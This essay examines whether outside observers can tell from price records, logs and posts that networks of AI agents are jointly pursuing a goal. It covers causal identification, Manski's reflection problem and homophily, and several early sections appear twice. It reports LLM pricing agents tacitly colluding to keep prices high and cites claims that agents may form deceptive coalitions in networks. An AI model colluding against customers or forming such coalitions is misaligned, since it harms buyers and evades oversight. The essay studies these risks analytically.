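# Inferring collective goal pursuit from observational data on deployed AI networks

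## What does it mean for a network of AI systems to pursue a goal together?

AI systems form a network when each one's actions affect what the others do, whether they exchange messages or only react to one another's prices. The members of a network pursue a goal together, or jointly steer an outcome, when they adjust to one another to bring that outcome about, and would adjust again if one route to it were blocked. Firms and individuals now run AI agents in networks that outsiders can watch but cannot freely experiment on, such as the agents that found one another online in 2026, the agent platform Moltbook, and markets in which software sets the prices.

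In a small market of the last kind, four firms sell similar products online, and each uses a program to set its price. A unit costs 1.00 to supply. If each firm charged the price that earned it the most given the other three prices, all four would settle at 1.33. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. An outsider who has only several months of price data finds that all the prices are close to 2.00. Are the programs working together to keep prices high?

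The costs and benchmark prices come from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which simulated a market where the sellers were large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit and gave it a table of the last 20 rounds but no way to send messages. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers, four of Google's Gemini captured 72 percent, and four of DeepSeek captured 24 percent. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. So sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages, at least in a laboratory. But the outsider cannot write the sellers' instructions or run each market 20 times, as Lee could.

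### A definition by behaviour

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can be agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts Christian List's view that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List thinks some collectives qualify. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals act, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Neither view helps much when the only data are four columns of prices, because prices don't record beliefs or wishes.

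*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a definition that doesn't require them. A group counts as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. For the four sellers, this means imagining one owner who wants the highest total profit and checking whether that owner's choices would predict the sellers' prices well.

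To have content, the claim that a group has a goal must cover what the group would have done in other circumstances. If the goal only has to be a good guide to behaviour in the recorded months, the test is far too easy. The goal "charge about 2.00" fits those months perfectly, and so does a goal that ranks all outcomes equally, since it fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a constant goal avoids false predictions only because it makes no real predictions.

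*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) makes the same point about single agents, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. A firm, however, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A price of 2.00 could still be like the rock if, for instance, it is a default setting that nobody has touched.

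Suppose that three of the four programs crash and their prices stay at 2.05 for a week. By Lee's figures, the fourth seller could drop its price to 1.50 and raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while each rival's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Total profit would fall from about 0.80 to 0.58. The imaginary single owner would therefore not cut the price, but a self-interested seller would, since the crashed programs cannot retaliate. The two might have charged exactly the same price in all the months before the crash.

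A network can have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to pick the action that the critic rates highest. Together they behave like a single agent that maximises reward, switching action when the rewards change.

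Agents can also share a goal without being a collective agent. Suppose two agents both want to maximise the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and 0 if they differ. Once both are choosing left, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there forever. A single agent in control of both choices would switch both to right. Under the behavioural definition, the two agents are therefore not a collective agent, even though they share a goal, unless each chooses in anticipation of how the other will respond.

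Collective agency also comes in degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model of each country as one agent predicted the new levels. Under median voting, the model's error was 89 percent smaller than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9 percent worse than the baseline. So how closely the same citizens resembled a single agent depended on the voting rule. The researchers were able to establish this because they could change the preferences, which they did more than a thousand times.

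### Five explanations for one price

At least five explanations would account for a steady price near 2.00, and they can be true in combination.

If the programs are jointly steering toward the high price, it should persist despite some obstacles. For example, if the sales platform stopped displaying rivals' prices, the programs would find another way to keep the price up, perhaps by sticking to a few round numbers.

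Agents may also act together because their *operators*, the people or firms that run them and can instruct, restart or override them, told them to. In 2015 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, that David Topkins, who had sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, would plead guilty to fixing prices there. According to the charge, Topkins and other sellers agreed on prices in conversations and then adopted pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement, and Topkins wrote some of the code. A record of poster prices would include the coordinated price changes but not the conversations.

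Operators can also push prices up without meaning to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pricing agents one of two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and the other mentioned that a lower price could raise sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to consistently higher ones, with profits close to a monopolist's. The wording people chose therefore affected prices, though it would be a stretch to call that a conspiracy.

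It is also hard to separate a program from its operator. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat will not adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. They count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Many pricing programs also cannot adapt on their own, so if the four prices recover after a disruption, an engineer may have made the adjustment.

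*Shared training* refers to the common models, data and training methods that make separate agents behave alike without contact. Lee's sellers all had the same market and instructions, but the outcome still varied greatly with the model. Gemini opened at the highest price of the four. If all four firms in the example had bought the same pricing assistant, they might have started high and stayed there because the assistant tended to price that way.

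Real cases are less clear-cut. *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* (2025) announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software many competing US landlords used to set rents. The government alleged that the software drew on landlords' private data and had features that limited price cuts. The settlement bars the software from using rivals' private data when it sets a rent. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported that it was approved in May 2026. Human choices were also involved, and if the allegations are true, the landlords had more in common than training, because current information about each could reach the others through the vendor.

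Agents that only copy each other can look as if they are pursuing a goal together. Suppose three programs follow the rule "charge a few cents less than the highest price on the page", and a fourth rarely changes its price. Prices will stay high and close together, even though none of the programs has the goal of keeping them high. In Lee's mixed markets, the other models priced a few cents below Gemini, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Those models did have a profit goal, but an outsider could reproduce much of the pattern without assuming one. A *copying model*, in which agents imitate what they can see and have no goals, is therefore a good baseline. To support a claim of joint steering, a model that assumes it has to predict the record better than the copying model does.

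The remaining explanation is that each program serves its own firm and the high price is a by-product, which may come from plain error. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who fit a wrong model of demand and then set the best price according to that model. It also reports that prices end up above the competitive level when one seller uses an algorithm that drives its *regret* towards zero and a rival works out how to exploit that algorithm. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best alternative policy, judged in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) identifies statistical mistakes and learned tit-for-tat as two ways some families of pricing algorithms come to charge too much.

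Tit-for-tat pricing is hard to classify as joint steering or not. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents answered a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, and their written reasoning showed concern about price wars. Economists call this tacit collusion. Treating such sellers as if they had a single owner predicts their behaviour well as long as retaliation works, but badly in a week when three programs crash. My reading of the behavioural definition would be too strict if it required success in every conceivable circumstance, so the answer depends on which circumstances one cares about.

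## What does it mean for a network of AI systems to pursue a goal together?

AI systems form a network when each one's actions affect what the others do, whether they exchange messages or only react to one another's prices. The members pursue a goal together, or jointly steer an outcome, when they adjust to one another to bring that outcome about, and would adjust again if something blocked one route to it. Firms and individuals now run AI agents in settings that outsiders can watch but cannot freely experiment on. Examples are the agents that found one another online in 2026, the agent platform Moltbook, and markets where software sets prices.

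Suppose a small market has four firms that sell similar products online, and each lets a program set its price. A unit costs 1.00 to supply. If each firm charged the price that earned it the most given the other three prices, all four would charge 1.33. A single owner of the four firms would charge 2.05. An outsider who has only several months of price data finds that all four prices are close to 2.00. Are the programs keeping the price high together?

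The cost and the two benchmark prices come from a market that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as the sellers. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit, showed it a table of the last 20 rounds and gave it no way to send messages. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competing sellers, four of Google's Gemini captured 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. So sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages, at least in a laboratory. Unlike Lee, however, the outsider can't write the sellers' instructions or run each market 20 times.

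### A definition by behaviour

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can be agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts Christian List's view that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List thinks some collectives meet these conditions. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals act, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Neither view is much use to someone who has only four columns of prices, because prices don't record beliefs or wishes.

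*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a definition that doesn't require them. A group counts as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour well by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. For the four sellers, this means imagining one owner who wants the highest total profit, and checking whether the prices that owner would set are good predictions of the actual prices.

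The claim that a group has a goal has content only if it covers what the group would have done in other circumstances. If the goal only has to be a good guide to behaviour in the recorded months, the test is far too easy. The goal "charge about 2.00" fits those months perfectly, and so does a goal that ranks all outcomes equally, which fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a constant goal yields no false predictions only because it yields no real ones.

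*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about single agents, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A price of 2.00 could be as unresponsive as the rock, for instance if it is a default setting that nobody has touched.

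Suppose that three of the four programs crash and leave their prices stuck at 2.05 for a week. By Lee's figures, the fourth seller could cut its price to 1.50 and raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while each rival's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Total profit would fall from about 0.80 to 0.58, so the imaginary single owner would leave the price alone. A self-interested seller would cut it, since the crashed programs cannot retaliate, even though it might have charged exactly the same price as the single owner in all the months before the crash.

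A system can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). A critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high rating, but together they behave like a single agent that maximises the reward itself and switches action when the rewards change.

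Conversely, agents can share a goal completely and still fail to be a collective agent. Suppose two agents receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and 0 if they differ. Once both choose left, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there forever. A single agent in control of both choices would switch both to right, but the two agents may not do so unless each chooses in anticipation of how the other will respond.

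Collective agency also comes in degrees. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution levels, Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model of each country as one agent predicted the new levels. Under median voting, the model's error was 89 percent smaller than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9 percent worse than the baseline. How closely a country resembled a single agent therefore depended on its voting rule. The researchers could establish this because they could change the citizens' preferences, which they did over a thousand times.

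### Five explanations for one price

At least five explanations would account for a steady price near 2.00, and several can be true at once.

If the programs are jointly steering the price, it should stay high despite some obstacles. For example, if the sales platform stopped displaying rivals' prices, the programs would find another way to keep the price up, perhaps by sticking to a few round numbers.

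An *operator*, the person or firm that runs an agent and can instruct, restart or override it, may instead have set the program up to keep prices high. In 2015 the US Department of Justice, in *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, announced that David Topkins had agreed to plead guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the charge, he and other sellers agreed on prices in conversations and then adopted pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement, and he wrote some of the code. A record of poster prices would include the coordinated changes but not the conversations.

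Operators can also push prices up unintentionally through the wording of their instructions, though it would be a stretch to call that a conspiracy. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pricing agents one of two instructions that differed only in a few lines. In one, they repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and in the other, they mentioned that a lower price could raise sales. Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were consistently higher under the one about long-run profit, with profits close to a monopolist's.

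The boundary between a program and its operator is also unclear. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat will not adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, though its designers would probably have built it differently had they known. They count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. The same reasoning applies to a pricing program that no longer learns. If the four prices recover after a disruption, an engineer may have made the adjustment.

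*Shared training* covers the common models, data and training methods that make separate agents behave alike without contact. Lee's sellers all faced the same market with the same instructions, but the outcome varied widely with the model. Gemini opened at the highest price of the four. If all four firms in the example had bought the same pricing assistant, they might have set high prices at the start and kept them there because of the same built-in tendency.

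Real cases are less clear-cut. *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* (2025) announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software competing US landlords used to set rents. The government alleged that the software drew on landlords' private data and had features that limited price cuts. The settlement bars the software from using rivals' private data when it sets a rent. A court approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). If the allegations are true, the landlords had more in common than training, because information about each could affect the others' rents through RealPage.

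Agents that only copy each other can look as if they are pursuing a goal together. Suppose three programs follow the rule "charge a few cents less than the highest price on the page", and a fourth rarely changes its price. Prices will stay high and close together, though none of the programs is aiming for high prices. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini's partners priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Those models did have a profit goal, but an outsider could reproduce much of the pattern without assuming one. A *copying model*, in which agents imitate what is visible and have no goal, is therefore a good baseline. To support a claim of joint steering, a model that includes it has to predict the record better than the copying model does.

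The remaining explanation is that each program serves its own firm and the high price is a by-product, possibly of plain error. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who fit a wrong model of demand and then set the best price under that model. The same paper reports that prices end up above the competitive level when one seller uses an algorithm that keeps *regret* low and a rival optimises against that algorithm. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best alternative policy, judged in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) identifies statistical mistakes and learned tit-for-tat as two ways in which some pricing algorithms come to charge too much.

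It is hard to say whether tit-for-tat pricing is joint steering. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own over several rounds, and their written reasoning dwelt on avoiding price wars. Economists call this tacit collusion. Treating the sellers as if they had a single owner predicts their behaviour well as long as retaliation works, but badly in the week when three programs crash. The behavioural definition doesn't specify how wide a range of circumstances the prediction has to cover, so tit-for-tat sellers can conform to it only if that range is narrow.

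*AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, treats an agreement that software carries out as plainly illegal. When algorithms merely react to one another in predictable ways, the same ban applies only if their conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice.

### What an outsider can record

Prices are often the easiest record to get. An outsider with luck, a subpoena or a cooperative platform may have others.

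| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and trades | What each seller charged and sold, and when | Instructions, often costs, and every situation that never arose |
| Public posts | What agents wrote where others could read it | Private messages, and any human hand in the writing |
| Server logs | Which account requested what, and when | The reason for the request, and what the agent did with the result |
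| Private transcripts with reasoning | Instructions, messages and the model's written reasoning | The computation that produced the action |
| Dates of outages and rule changes | When part of the network lost a tool or came under a new rule | All behaviour, which has to come from another record |

Server logs are useful mostly because they record *exposure*, meaning what an agent could see before it acted, whether or not it attended to it. Copying requires exposure, but shared training can make agents act alike without it, so the order in which agents loaded one another's posts or prices can rule out some explanations for their similar behavior.

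The gap in the price record is serious under the definition above. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a price history as one path through a program's policy, which does not show how the program would respond off that path. It adds that a shift in demand can be hard to distinguish from strategy. Transcripts contain reasons but may not fill the gap, because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what produced its action. Lee therefore treats the sellers' written plans as description and draws no conclusions from them about mechanism.

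All of these are *observational data*, records of what happened when the researcher changed nothing. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system to see how the rest responds. Fish and colleagues intervened in a simulated market by resetting it to an earlier point, replacing an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and letting the market run on. Prices came out substantially higher. This is much stronger evidence that the reasoning mattered than any number of transcripts in which sellers who worry about price wars also charge more, but nobody outside the firms can run this experiment on a live market.

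Without interventions, there is always a risk of a *confounder*, a cause of two things that makes them move together although neither affects the other. If the wholesale price of the product rises, all four sellers raise their prices in the same week, which looks like coordination in the data. An update from a shared software vendor would have the same effect.

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they can sometimes use a *natural experiment*, which is a change they did not make, such as an outage or a new law, that affects some members of a network and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. If a data centre fails and takes down two of the four pricing programs, the outsider can watch the other two. But Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, warn that standard causal methods break down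 when one agent's actions affect others. The two programs that kept running are reacting to the two that stopped, so their behaviour does not show what would have happened without the outage.

The underlying question is *identification*, or whether even an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation among its rivals. There are formal reasons to expect that records of behaviour alone often cannot.

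### Why the question matters for safety

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that most alignment methods assume a single powerful system. They argue that very general abilities might first appear in large future networks of more limited agents, where people may not recognise them immediately. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the nearer-term claim that agents which avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in certain communication networks.

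Jørgensen and colleagues are motivated by the worry that a "super-agent" could have goals that none of its members has. The four sellers are a mild version of this. Each program was instructed to earn money for its own firm, and customers pay a market-wide price of 2.00 that no one asked for.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the high price comes from a tendency of one widely used model, retraining that model should bring the price down. If an operator arranged it, the operator can be made to stop. If the programs are acting together to keep the price high, removing one seller or closing one channel should have little effect, because the others would find another way to maintain it.

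## Why can't watching alone show that a network has a goal?

A market in which two agents ignore each other can leave the same price record as one in which one agent follows the other. A longer record doesn't help, because the two records would match indefinitely. An observer needs other information, such as what happens when someone forces a price to change. Even if that reveals that one agent follows the other, it shows only influence, not that the two are steering the market together.

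### Two markets with the same record

Suppose two agents each set a high or a low price every day. In model A, neither agent observes the other, but both react to a demand signal that the outsider can't see, perhaps a forecast that both firms buy. The signal is on half the time. Each agent independently prices high with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. In model B, there is no signal. The first agent prices high on a random half of the days, and the second then matches the first agent's price with probability 0.82.

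| First agent | Second agent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| Low | Low | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| High | Low | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Low | High | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |

The models also give the same forecasts. On days when the first agent prices low, the second prices high 18 percent of the time (0.09 out of 0.50), whichever model is true.

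Now suppose someone forces the first agent to price low. In model A the signal is still on half the time and the second agent doesn't respond to the change, so it prices high with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In model B the second agent still matches the first 82 percent of the time, so it prices high with probability 0.18. The predictions differ because in model A the first agent's low price is evidence that the signal is off only when the agent chose that price itself.

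One experiment may not be enough. In another model, C, the second agent prices at random and the first matches it with probability 0.82. This model would produce the same table, and if the first agent were forced to price low, the second would still price low with probability 0.5, as in model A. To tell A from C, someone would have to force the second agent's price.

### Influence and steering

If the forced price brings the second agent down to 0.18, then the first agent influences the second. But the second could be a short script that copies a number from a web page and has no aim. Showing steering requires further comparisons, in which someone changes the circumstances of both agents and watches what they do.

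One way to test for a goal is to block a route to it. Suppose the platform stops showing the first agent's price to the second. If the second agent is a copier that picks at random when it sees no price, agreement falls from 82 to 50 percent. Agents pursuing agreement as a goal would look for another source of the price, such as a comparison site. Switching to another source isn't conclusive evidence of a goal, since someone may have given a plain copier a backup data feed.

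The other contrast is to change what the outcome is worth. Suppose the hypothesized goal is joint profit, and a cheaper competitor enters the market, so that both agents now lose money by pricing high. A copier will still raise its price when the first agent does. Agents pursuing profit should stop pricing high once they notice the losses. If they keep finding new ways to hold prices up while losing money, the outsider may have misidentified the goal, and the agents may be pursuing high prices as an end in themselves.

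Real agents give mixed results on such tests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid toward a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. The drop from 100 to 17 percent is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door. The remaining 17 percent is a reason not to conclude too much when a network continues a behavior that is no longer useful.

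Failure to find another route to an outcome also doesn't show that a network lacked the goal. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability, whatever its goal. For example, if two pricing programs let the price collapse when the platform hides their rivals' prices, they might have been pursuing a high price but been unable to find another way to maintain it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

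The two-agent example illustrates a very general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions about causes into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level, seeing, covers questions such as how often the second agent prices high when the first prices low. The second level, doing, covers questions such as how often the second agent would price high if someone forced the first to price low. The third level, imagining, covers questions such as what the second agent would have done last Tuesday if the first had acted differently, given what both actually did.

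Their medical example shows how much the first two levels can differ. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74 percent survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 percent would. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Those patients do well on it, but it kills the others.

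The causal hierarchy theorem shows that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at the next. If one drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing one for which they do would be zero. A stronger result holds for the step from observing to intervening, where for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but differs in what would happen under some intervention.

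If the visible variables depend on one another at all, the proof constructs a rival model in which a single hidden variable determines all of them, with frequencies chosen to produce the same record. The visible variables in this rival have no effect on each other, so forcing one changes none of the others. Model A is essentially this kind of rival to model B.

If the visible variables look unrelated, the construction instead adds an influence that doesn't show up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which patients recover half the time with or without a treatment, although treating everyone would raise recovery to 75 percent. The patients whom the treatment would help never get it. So an outsider who finds no correlation between two agents' prices can't conclude that neither influences the other.

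The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. Agents that react to one another form a loop, but the outsider can usually remove it by treating each day's price as a separate variable. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the mechanism beyond the data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general argument against causal inference, since partial knowledge of which variables can affect which others is often enough to infer the effects of interventions from observational data.

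The third level, imagining, also matters because people will ask about particular episodes, such as whether last March's price rise would have happened without the platform's price display. Even perfect experiments don't generally settle questions like this, though repeated experiments could answer a question about doing, such as whether these sellers generally find another route when someone blocks one.

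### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed that even without hidden causes, it can be impossible to measure how much a group influences its members. He called this the reflection problem. In Manski (2006), *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing of optics could watch any number of people at mirrors without working out whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

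The algebra is short. Take many separate markets and suppose that each seller sets its price by the rule

price = β × (average price in its market) + γ × (its own cost),

where β measures how strongly sellers follow the group. Averaging both sides over a market and solving gives

average price = γ / (1 − β) × average cost.

If all the sellers in a market have the same cost, they all charge γ / (1 − β) times that cost, and an observer can learn only that multiple from the data. With β = 0 and γ = 2, sellers ignore each other and charge double their cost. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, they follow each other's prices strongly but still charge double their cost. In both cases a cost of 1.00 leads to a price of 2.00 and a cost of 1.50 leads to 3.00, so observing more such markets would not help distinguish them.

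The calculation in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, lets researchers determine β, the effect of a market's average price on a seller's price, if costs differ both within and between markets. A seller's price depends on its own cost, with coefficient γ, and on the average cost in its market, with coefficient βγ / (1 − β). Researchers can calculate β from these two coefficients. If every market has the same average cost, the second term is a constant, and researchers can't distinguish it from a general markup.

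Even then, sellers may be responding directly to their rivals' costs rather than following one another's prices, which would produce the same equation. The two explanations predict different effects when the pricing rule itself changes. Suppose a software update makes sellers pass on more of their own costs. If they follow one another's prices, each seller's increase also raises the others' prices, so the total effect is larger than if they respond directly to costs.

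Manski also found that researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whose behaviour each member responds to. If the sellers in a market are identical, every price equals the average price, so a model with β = 1 and γ = 0 fits perfectly. He warns that researchers may mistake an estimate close to these values for proof of strong influence, when the model fits by definition.

These results depend on the set-up. The calculation above assumes a linear rule in which members respond to the group's average. Manski's extension to non-linear rules assumes that only one stable outcome is possible, and he notes that several possible outcomes could make identification easier. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem disappears if agents respond to more than one group. This may help with networks whose members watch different, overlapping sets of neighbours, provided the outsider knows who watches whom.

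### Likeness or influence?

Even when we know which agents watch which, it can be hard to tell whether one influenced another, because agents may have chosen whom to watch. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might have jumped because Joey's example inspired him. They might instead be friends because both like thrills, and would both have jumped without any influence. Or they might both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in November 1940. Stopping Joey would tend to stop Ian only in the first case.

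Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who connects with whom and how they behave, no amount of observation can separate influence from homophily without further assumptions. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's behaviour yesterday is a clue to Joey's trait. Because they are friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does today. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if they never affect each other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour, adding a third friend or assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear doesn't solve the problem.

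Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method for getting around this problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a lopsided correlation looks like evidence of influence. They simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody and a hidden trait drove all the behaviour. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the correlation was still lopsided in the direction expected from influence.

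Copying can also be mistaken for a built-in tendency. In a second simulation, people in two clusters began with random choices and then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. The people in each cluster shared a trait that had no effect on their choices. After a few hundred steps, the trait still predicted the choice because copying had made each cluster more uniform. Later in the same run, the association reversed.

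This second result matters for AI networks because an outsider could easily mistake copying for an effect of shared training. If agents that run on the same model mostly read one another's posts, copying alone will make their behaviour correlate with which model they run on.

In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) mapped the first twelve days of Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where the posters are meant to be AI agents. The data covered 20,040 posts and 15,083 active accounts. Among the hundred best-connected accounts, they found a tight cluster of 14 that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few forums. These accounts may have drawn one another in, one person may have set up all 14, or separate agents with similar instructions may have found the same forums on their own. Price and colleagues make no claim about intent, because public posts can't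 show how much of the activity came from human prompting.

An outsider could separate similarity from influence by recording the traits that matter, but this is rarely practical for people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that it generally requires a high degree of control over data collection and very rich, expensive data. It also names shared environments as a second common confounder, since people with ties tend to live through the same events. AI agents are easier to study in one respect, because much of what makes two agents alike is in their model version, instructions and stored memory, which an operator could in principle record, though outsiders seldom get to see such records.

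### Behaviour doesn't determine a goal

The earlier results show that the outsider can't learn how each agent would respond in every possible situation. Even if the outsider knew this, the goal would still be ambiguous.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a seller always matches its rival's last price, and this is the most profitable policy. An observer could conclude that the seller wants profit, but the policy is also the best one for an agent that simply likes to match prices. Economists have long faced the same problem when they treat choices as revealing preferences. Manski points out that a choice shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as much as the others, not how they rank the rest.

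That argument assumes the agent is good at getting what it wants, an assumption Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped in 2018. An agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it pursues that goal, so almost any goal will fit the behaviour if the observer is also free to assume any level of competence.

In Lee's simulation, the prices set by four copies of GPT drifted above the monopoly price. The copies could be profit-seekers who misjudge demand, competent agents who like high prices, or agents who hate high prices and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy them. The last reading is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations won't rule it out, because absurd pairings of goal and competence can be as simple to write down as sensible ones. We can dismiss it here because Lee told the models to maximise profit. An outsider who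 saw only the prices would need to assume something about the sellers' competence to infer their goal.

With a network the observer must also decide whether the goal belongs to the group or to its members.

Experiments can narrow the choice of goals. Arghal and colleagues cite a result showing that an observer who can design new environments for an agent can, in principle, work out its goal. The result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, always acts optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to each new situation. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents that run on language models.

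Ruling out a group goal is sometimes easier than showing that one exists. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its way of acting changes in at least some circumstances. They prove, under certain technical conditions, that a group is not a non-trivial agent if each member sticks to one decision rule whatever happens to the rest of the system. If the outsider could read the code of two pricing programs and found that neither program's rule ever changes, they could conclude under those conditions that the pair alone is not pursuing a goal, though the pair together with the engineers who rewrite the rules might be.

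### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think these difficulties are a sign that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise the behavioural approach, arguing that when a goal predicts a system's actions, this shows only how well an observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

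They develop the argument with a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. If it heads for the cheese, it might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. The same problem arises for four sellers who might be after high prices, high profits, or high profits until the end of the quarter.

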